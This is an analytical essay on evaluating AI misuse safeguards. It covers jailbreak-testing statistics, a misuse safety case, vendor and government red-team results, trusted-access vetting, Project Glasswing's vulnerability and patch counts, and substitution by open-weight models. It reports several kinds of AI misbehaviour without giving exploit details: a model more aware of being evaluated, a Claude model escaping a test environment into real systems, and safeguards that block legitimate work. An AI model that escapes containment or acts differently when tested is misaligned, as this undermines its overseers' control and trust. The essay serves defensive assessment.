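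If a safeguard blocks all 300 harmful requests in such a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of requests.) The rate could be higher if attackers send requests unlike the ones in the test.

Attackers try more than once. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore also measure how long an expert needs to defeat the safeguards, particularly with a universal jailbreak.

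The remaining measure is repair time, from the discovery of a jailbreak to a working fix. Fable 5 returned with a repaired classifier 19 days after the government's order in June, though some of that time was spent waiting for permission. Speed alone is a poor target because a developer can fix almost any jailbreak quickly by blocking far more than necessary. Developers should rerun the over-refusal tests before counting a repair as finished.

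### A safety case for misuse safeguards

None of these measures shows whether a model is safe enough to release. A 97% refusal rate might be high enough for requests to write phishing emails but much too low for requests to help make a pandemic virus. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use such measures in deciding whether a model is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The paper's example involves a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less expected harm than a limit *T*, which it might express in deaths or dollars a year.

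The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first choose a set of harmful requests that represent the help a malicious user would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's) and plots how many requests each red-teamer has got answered against the hours they spent trying to evade the safeguards.

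Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately. A red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and its results would be erratic. So in the main test the red-teamers keep their accounts, but they learn when they would have lost one and take a time penalty. A second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. If a red-teamer needed 20 hours to get the answers and would have lost three accounts, with a 15-hour penalty for each, the developer would record 65 hours.

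The developer then feeds these times into an *uplift model*, which estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed without the AI model, with an unprotected version, and with the protected one. The estimate depends on how long people are willing to persist and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up some of that time. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

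| How long the person persists | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| One year | 10% | 7% | 26% | 14% |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The safeguards in this example stop everyone who gives up after a month. The few people who persist for a year account for 70% of the additional successes that the model still enables despite its safeguards. A safeguard that works mainly by annoying people until they give up would do little to stop this group.

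The developer compares the added harm with *T* and releases the model only if the harm is lower. After release it keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before its estimate exceeds *T*. For the whole argument to work, several claims have to be true:

- The model can add to this kind of risk only by helping novices in the way the developer tested.
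- The tests, if they are wrong, underestimate the safeguards.
- The uplift model, if it is wrong, overestimates the harm.
- The developer can correct a problem before the risk passes the limit. The example allows one month, which Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary figure.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

It is hard to establish that tests show how well safeguards will work in use. The test requests have to resemble what attackers would ask, and the red-teamers have to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for. The model also has to behave in tests as it does in use. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives more reason to doubt that Astra behaves the same way in tests and in use, though it doesn't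 prove that Astra acts differently when it suspects a test.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible way to reach a decision. A developer might instead show that its model is too weak to need safeguards, or society might better protect the things attackers would target.

### Which assumption drives the answer

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. At the average success rates in the table, one would succeed without the model, five with an unprotected model and two with a protected one. The unprotected model adds four successes a year and the protected model adds one, so the safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk.

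Here is what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Added successes, unprotected | Added successes, protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 1 |
| 200 attempts a year, with or without the model | 8 | 2 |
| The model tempts 50 more people to try | 6.5 | 2 |
| Success without the model is 0.5% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Success with an unprotected model is 10% | 9 | 1 |
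| Success with a protected model is 3% | 4 | 2 |
| A public jailbreak removes the protection for three months | 4 | 1.75 |

The protected success rate has a large effect because the result depends on a small difference between two small percentages, so an error of one percentage point doubles it. The success rate with an unprotected model, which capability tests help to estimate, doesn't affect the last column if the developer measures the protected rate directly. If the developer instead assumes that the safeguards remove three-quarters of whatever the model adds, raising the unprotected rate to 10% increases the last column to 2.25.

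The last row shows how much fast repairs matter. With a release limit of two added successes a year, this developer could tolerate a public jailbreak for four months of the year, if the rest of the calculation is right.

The developer calculates expected harm by multiplying the expected number of successes by the harm each would cause. For a biological attack, the estimate of harm per success could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and red teaming will not improve it. The number of attempts is also hard to know, because people planning such attacks hide their plans. The finding that safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the harm per success and isn't affected by a proportional change in the number of attempts. But a safety case also needs the absolute level of expected harm, which may depend more on guesses about attackers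 than on anything the testers measured.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI hasn't published a calculation like this for Astra, but its card reports many of the component tests. One used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against the model without its usual classifiers.

| Type of prompt | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
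| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The gap between Astra and Sol exaggerates the progress. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's own result is better evidence of progress, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that played no part in its training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that could adapt to a model's replies over several turns.

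OpenAI then attacked the model and its safeguards together. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the model under test alone. Much of the internal red teaming had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, which outsiders can't see. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The search for new ones found some that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

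Four private red-teaming organisations also tried to find jailbreaks. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, a considerable advantage over ordinary users. Some jailbreaks make a model noticeably less capable, so OpenAI counted one only if it unlocked things the policies forbid and left the model competent enough to do them. None of the four found a jailbreak that met both criteria. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are not easy to find, but little evidence about whether a narrow trick could unlock one useful step.

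The card also reports that Daybreak Blue access, which is for verified defenders, makes almost no difference to Astra's performance on advanced offensive work but a large difference on defensive work. With Blue access, Astra completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming tasks. These gains are useful to defenders, but an attacker who got through the vetting for Blue would have them too.

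### Anthropic's tests of Fable

SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic then gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns per task and let it go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

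Fable 5's classifiers sent any cyber work they detected to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable consequently performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the safeguards removed most of the advantage a malicious user would have gained from the newer model. But the fallback model can become the weak point, although an attacker who breaks it gets a less capable model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack evaluations of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model.

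Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing them can show how much the extra safeguards hinder honest users. paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A refusal test on cyber prompts would have missed the gap because it affects programmers doing other work.

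### How long government testers need

AISI's red team has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the work now takes longer. The UK government reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Davies (2025), who leads the red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. Biological safeguards took about five hours to defeat, while safeguards against other kinds of harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Davies credits the gains to engineering effort, so developers can't rely on greater capability to make a model more secure.

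The results from 2026 are similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

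Six or seven hours is a big improvement on ten minutes, but it is short compared with an attempt that lasts months, so in Clymer and colleagues' model it would barely reduce anyone's chance of success. The safeguards would still work if a novice needed far longer than an AISI expert or kept losing accounts along the way. Both are plausible, since AISI's team are professionals. Neither would hold once somebody published the jailbreak, because others could use it without repeating the expert's work. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice. It also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours.

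Fable 5 did better than these models, since no tester had found a universal jailbreak before launch. But when Amazon reported its narrow jailbreak, testers and officials had no agreed way to rate its severity. Anthropic has since started developing a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A common scale would make "no serious jailbreaks found" mean the same thing in different companies' cards. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable through the bug bounty platform HackerOne.

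Testing can continue after release. OpenAI has described ongoing work with AISI, not tied to a particular release, on the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Astra's card, however, lists no government tester of its safeguards.

### Vetting, customer controls and staff response

The Astra card describes account enforcement and trusted access but gives no test results for either, such as how many dishonest applicants Daybreak's reviewers would approve or how long a malicious account would last. Blue access raises exploit completion from 2.4% to 92%, so such results may matter more than a further one-point gain in the refusal rate.

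Classifiers get more attention than other safeguards partly because they are convenient to test. A developer can run 10,000 prompts overnight, add any jailbreaks it finds to the training data, change the classifier and run the prompts again. A test of vetting needs people, documents and reviewers' time, and produces a few dozen results. Customer controls are harder to test because they run on other people's computers. Staff response depends on who is on duty, so a good result in March may not hold in August.

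Test applications would be the most direct way to measure how well vetting works. The developer could recruit 60 volunteers to apply under their real names with false reasons for wanting access, without telling the reviewers which applications were tests. If the reviewers approved six, the best estimate would be that 10% of dishonest applicants get through, but the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 20%. At those rates, between 2 and 10 of the 50 malicious applicants in the earlier vetting example would get through. The developer should also include honest applicants with unusual paperwork, such as researchers at small foreign universities, to find out how often the reviewers reject them.

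Testers who used real passports would not be testing the ID check, but forging documents for the purpose is generally illegal. Clymer and colleagues suggest using expert judgement for methods that testers can't legally try. They also note that a developer needs to run this kind of evaluation only once for each set of identity checks, which makes the expense easier to justify.

An auditor could test customer controls by visiting a sample of organisations with Red Team Access. The auditor could check, for example, whether an agent on a tester's machine can connect to an address that isn't on the approved list, and whether the login of someone who left last month still works. Between visits, the developer could run a harmless server and have customers' agents try to reach it. A successful connection would show immediately that the customer's filter wasn't working, but a failed one would be only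 weak evidence that it was, because a careless customer could block that one address and leave the rest open.

A developer could use drills to test its staff. It might open an account under a false name, use it for a scripted attack on its own isolated network, and time how long its systems take to flag the account and its investigators take to close it. Attackers have taken over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a drill in which the ban took two days would be a failure for that kind of attack. Where customers store their own conversations and receive the alerts, the drill should include them to check that someone reads the alerts.

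Drills take investigators away from real cases, and a team that expects a drill may dismiss a genuine attack as an exercise. A few unannounced drills a year would probably be enough to find the worst delays.

### Who sets the test

OpenAI wrote the policy that Astra's safeguards enforce, chose most of the test prompts, defined what counts as a serious jailbreak, and decided that the results were good enough. Even AISI's test of GPT-5.5 used malicious queries supplied by OpenAI. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to make each of these choices leniently, and may do so without noticing.

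One outside test suggests that results depend on the choice of questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted biology requests into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, then used them to test Astra with its safeguards active. Astra refused 82.9% of the first kind and allowed 95.3% of the second, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own prompts, the model without these safeguards had responded safely to 97% of dual-use requests and 99.8% of severe ones. Both sets of tests show Astra becoming safer and somewhat more restrictive, but in the outside test it answered a much larger share of the requests that the tester wanted refused.

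This doesn't prove that OpenAI's test was too easy. SecureBio may want models to refuse requests that OpenAI deliberately permits, and it has noted that the answers it counts as failures vary in risk. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have a more favourable view of Astra and couldn't tell that a reasonable expert would disagree about what models should refuse.

Developers have reasonable grounds for doing much of the testing themselves. They know where their systems are weak, and they can make testers' attacks more effective by showing them the systems' private reasoning and blocking decisions. Some of the test prompts would also be dangerous to publish. Developers do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI reported the jailbreaks that its own search found and the rise in needless refusals, and Anthropic's benchmark table included the performance lost to Fable 5.1's safeguards.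 OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

Outside testers can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI's four red-teaming organisations have worked with it across several launches, which makes them better at finding weaknesses but also gives them a relationship to protect. A government tester has less to lose commercially, though it may depend on the developer's goodwill for early access. Testing would probably work best if the developer provided deep access and outsiders wrote some of the questions, keeping them secret until the test.

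Safeguard tests also need a pass mark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that when Anthropic makes decisions about its risk thresholds, "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." The complaint is about capability tests, but it applies equally to safeguards. In one exercise, graders estimated that the biology work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, and thinks such decisions are usually good, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. If Anthropic wrote that number down before testing began, outsiders could check whether it had changed afterwards.

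## Measuring benefits and harms after release

Tests before release rely on attackers and honest users that the testers invented. After release, the developer can observe real attackers and users, and assess whether its access rules do more good than harm.

An access rule is beneficial overall if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate work it blocks. Both amounts depend on what would have happened under a different rule, which the figures that developers publish most readily don't take into account. Suppose a developer bans 500 accounts in a year and its vetted users find 5,000 software flaws. If 450 of the banned users were working with another model the next day, the bans achieved much less than the total implies. Vetted access also achieved much less than its total implies if software makers have fixed only 100 of the flaws. Even those fixes count as a benefit of the restriction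 only if an open release would have led to fewer fixes or let attackers exploit the flaws first.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a benefit that a count of flaws would miss.

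*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch what they find in their own software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far the serious findings had got by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
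| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was real, and people agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some reports that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to have them straight away.)

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many are overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched and so leaves out those that take longest to fix.

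Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, but the result still suggests that too few people were able to make repairs, a shortage that restricting or widening access to the strongest model does little to address.

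In May, Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, recorded 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, of which 97 had patches. By the end of November, the totals were 5,087 and 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The share with patches doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

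The security company VulnCheck gives the harshest outside assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". That comparison is unfair in two respects. The 37,966 are candidates generated by the model, and most have never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which lists far fewer fixes than its summary dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noted this gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The two may count different things, but an outsider can't reconcile them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar complaint about the May figures,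 objecting that Anthropic withholds the details and asks readers to trust it.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, since the ledger has many withdrawn and duplicate entries. But the percentage covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside reviewers checked, of which they confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A duplicate entry can still describe a real flaw.

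The criticism of severity ratings is better founded. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. A headline count of serious flaws could therefore fall by almost half after maintainers review it. Unreviewed findings are even less reliable. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. Of the 34 reports they had published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess.

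The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also describes a rising rate of rediscovery. This makes Glasswing harder to judge. If others can find a flaw, attackers can too, so fixing it early was worth more. But if somebody else would have reported it anyway, the restricted model added less. Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from January 2027, they will normally get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90 for both.

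Counting the flaws exploited in real attacks would come closer to measuring what people care about. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of flaws, and knew of attacks using only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. It could equally mean that the patches arrived in time, as the project intended, or that other attacks have gone unnoticed. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that people found without Mythos would help to distinguish between the explanations.

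In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." The admission is believable because a company has little reason to understate its own success. However, the statement included no measure of cyber risk, so nobody can tell how far short the project fell. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the shortfall to limited human review, which had covered only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

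### Honest work that the rules block

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much legitimate work the safeguards prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the default safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", and it is still trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding.

Individual accounts suggest that safeguards burden some users far more than others. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic's verification programme approved that afternoon, a delay of a few hours. The virologist in Taiwan who had no institutional account could not apply to OpenAI. An executive at the security firm SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. Fewer refusals probably helped, but this case is harder to interpret because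 the new model was also more capable and OpenAI chose the testimonial.

A false-alarm rate is a poor measure of the harm to honest users because the effects of a blocked request vary so much. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard blocks 1,000 requests from honest users. In 800 cases, the user loses five minutes rewording the request or trying another model. In 150 cases, the user waits two eight-hour working days for approval, and in the other 50, the user abandons the project. The quick retries take about 67 hours in total and the approval delays take 2,400, so 15% of the blocks account for nearly all of the lost time. These totals leave out the 50 abandoned projects, one of which might have been the most valuable work affected.

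A developer could learn something about how its safeguards affect users from its own logs, by following what people do after it blocks a request. The logs would not show people who leave for a competitor or who stop asking because they expect a refusal. To reach them, the developer would have to survey former customers and rejected applicants.

### Why more bans can mean less misuse

The number of malicious accounts a developer bans is roughly the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose a developer has 100 malicious accounts one year and detects half of them, so it bans 50. The next year it has 60, and better monitoring detects 90%, so it bans 54. Bans rose even though the number of malicious accounts fell by 40%. If monitoring had got worse, bans could have fallen while misuse grew.

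Detection can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months. The company's risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result. A low number of flags during those months would not have been good evidence that misuse was rare, because the classifier could have missed it.

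Detection also affects which kinds of misuse appear in the statistics. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis of banned cyber users had used AI for attack tools such as malware. Malware is fairly easy to recognise, but a fraudster's request for a polite email to a company's help desk is much harder to identify as misuse. The share of malware among all misuse could therefore be a good deal lower.

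Some banned accounts also matter more than others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared what the banned users did with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Their results cast doubt on whether an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. The total number of banned accounts is even less informative, because it counts a bored teenager the same as a spying operation.

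A partial remedy is to compare two samples, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose a developer's classifiers identify 60 malicious accounts, outside tips identify 40, and 20 are on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the accounts in the tips. If they also caught half of all malicious accounts, there are about 120 in total, so the developer has found 80 and missed about 40.

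This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, which they probably aren't. A clumsy attacker is more likely both to trigger a classifier and to prompt a tip, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The true number missed is therefore probably more than 40. Even a rough lower bound would be more useful than a count of bans alone.

### Blocked users who switch to another model

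Some of the people a developer blocks will get the same help elsewhere. A simple formula allows for this *substitution*:

attempts × share blocked × share without an equal substitute

If malicious users make 200 attempts and the safeguards block 80%, that is 160 blocked attempts. If the user could switch to something equally good in 60% of those cases, the safeguards deny comparable help in only the remaining 40%, or 64 cases.

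Denying help to these 64 users prevents fewer than 64 attacks, because most of their attempts would have failed anyway. If comparable help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%, denying it 64 times prevents between two and three successful attacks on average. The formula also leaves out any time the other 96 users lost in switching.

The share without an equal substitute depends mostly on how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, trail the restricted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), got a similar result for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese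 company Z.ai released in June. Its cyber abilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, reached the abilities that Glasswing had been set up to keep from attackers. The company announced it in August and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In one comparison, reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.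 They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

How good a substitute GLM-5.3 is depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these scores:

| Ability | Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding flaws | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |

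Blocking the kind of flaw-finding tested in CyberGym now denies attackers very little, but blocking exploit development still denies them something, particularly as GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench. Developers should therefore apply the formula separately to each restricted ability.

The benefit also changes over time. Suppose the 160 blocked attempts are spread evenly over a year. For the first five months no open model is as good, and 90% of the blocked users have no equal substitute. Then a comparable open model is released, and the share drops to 20%. The safeguards deny comparable help in 60 cases before the release and about 19 after it, so about three-quarters of the benefit comes in the first five months.

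The same calculation applies to defenders' head start. Mythos Preview was just under five months ahead of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. On 26 August, shortly before attackers could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic's dashboard listed 4,576 confirmed flaws in open-source software. At about that time it showed 421 patches, roughly 9% of that total. Glasswing partners had also fixed an unknown number of flaws in their own products, which may well be the larger benefit. For open-source software, though, most of the head start passed before the repairs were made.

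The feared wave of attacks has not been visible so far. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is slight, because a month is short and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no logs with a developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

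Honest users can also switch to another model, which reduces the harm from over-refusal, but they may find switching harder than criminals do. A hospital's lawyers might forbid it to send code to an unfamiliar provider, and a small firm may lack the hardware to run a large model itself. If so, a restriction could inconvenience defenders for longer than it hinders attackers, and a developer that measured substitution only among malicious users would miss this difference.

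### Studies that could measure the effect

Several kinds of study could estimate what an access rule does. Each is good for some purposes and nearly useless for others.

| Study | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged rollout in random order | Whether access helps defenders fix more | Rare misuse |
| Before and after a rule change | A sudden change in blocks or complaints | Whether the rule caused a slow change in attacks |
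| Matched users with and without access | Likely benefits where random order is impossible | Effects of differences that nobody recorded |
| Audit of a random sample | How much misuse the monitors miss | What would have happened under another rule |
| Incident investigation | How a particular safeguard failed | How often it fails |

Anthropic rolled out Glasswing in stages, but it chose the early members for the importance of their software, so they differ from the later ones in ways that also affect how fast they fix flaws. Admitting members in random order would remove this problem. Suppose a developer has approved 400 security teams and draws lots to give 200 of them access now and the rest in eight weeks. If the early group repairs more flaws during those eight weeks, the access is very likely the reason. Drawing lots would take little extra work in a programme that already has a queue,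 though a hospital under attack should be able to get access sooner.

A trial with 200 approved accounts in each group would provide almost no information about misuse. If one approved account in 1,000 is malicious, each group would contain an average of 0.2 malicious accounts, so both groups would probably have none.

Comparing results before and after a change takes less effort and is sometimes good enough. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, any drop in interrupted conversations would have appeared almost at once and had few other possible explanations. A rise in attacks is harder to attribute. In August 2026 Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5, and at the end of the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If attacks rose in the autumn, a before-and-after comparison would not show which release was responsible, or whether either was.

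The government's shutdown of Fable 5 in June offers a better way to measure benefits. Every user lost the model on the same evening, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. A researcher with access to company records could check whether teams that relied on Fable fixed flaws more slowly during the 19-day shutdown than teams that used other models.

Matching is least reliable when motivation affects the outcome. Teams that apply for trusted access probably care more about security than teams of the same size that don't, and would have fixed more flaws even without it. Entry rules sometimes happen to create a fairer comparison. Anthropic accepts some little-known testing firms for Red Team Access only if their business registration is at least a year old. A firm that registered 13 months ago is probably much like one that registered 11 months ago, except that only the older firm can get access.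 There may be too few firms close to the one-year cutoff to draw a confident conclusion, and a result about new businesses might not apply to banks.

Audits address the problem of undetected misuse most directly, because reviewers look at accounts that no monitor has flagged, but they need large samples. If reviewers read the activity of 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and found nothing malicious, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 1,000 malicious accounts in a million. Sampling more heavily from accounts with advanced access would reduce the uncertainty where it matters most. Audits can't cover customers whose conversations are not stored.

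Investigators can find causes that the other methods miss. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic examined three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and got into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Security* page. For misuse by people, a useful investigation would establish at which step the safeguards failed, what the model contributed, and whether the attacker could have used another model. A developer that answered these questions in a few dozen investigations would have evidence for the figure it uses in the substitution formula, at least for the attackers it catches.

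### What banks have learned from vetting customers

A trusted access programme has nearly the same parts as the customer checks that banks have run for decades under rules against money laundering. Banks verify identities, ask where money comes from, watch for odd transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

Compliance with these rules can be measured. An inspector can pull 200 customer files and count how many lack proof of identity. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, grades countries on whether they have the required laws. In a 2022 review, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% a decade earlier.

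Researchers can also test compliance by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. International standards required the firms to identify such clients. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, contrary to the countries' reputations.

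The effect on crime is much less certain. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, but that figure doesn't measure deterrence. Far more criminal money might flow without the banks' checks, or launderers may have moved to cash, shell companies and careless banks, leaving the total almost unchanged. Researchers can't easily tell which, because no comparable modern banking system lacks the checks. The number of suspicious transactions that banks report doesn't settle the question either, since a bank that fears a fine will report more of them whether or not its customers have become more criminal.

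A developer could end up in the same position, able to show that every Red Team account has a security key and a complete file without knowing whether attacks have become rarer. Unlike a bank, which sees only a payment, a developer can often see what a customer is trying to do. It can also vary its rules at random more easily than a bank can vary the law. Developers will lose these advantages if they extend the same rules to everyone before measuring anything.

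### Indicators a developer could publish

A developer could publish the following figures every three months. Their definitions should stay the same from one release to the next, or the confusion over Glasswing's 217 and 629 fixes will recur. Detection rates could help attackers, so it might publish them a few months late and as ranges.

| Indicator | Detail that makes it useful |
| --- | --- |
| Applications approved and rejected | Median and longest waits, by tier, country and size of organisation |
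| Honest requests blocked | An estimate from people who read a random sample of blocks, with the shares that users retried, delayed or abandoned |
| Flaws reported, confirmed and patched | Severity as the maintainers rate it, and the age of the unpatched reports |
| Malicious accounts found | The source of each lead, and the share of planted test accounts that the monitors caught in the same period |
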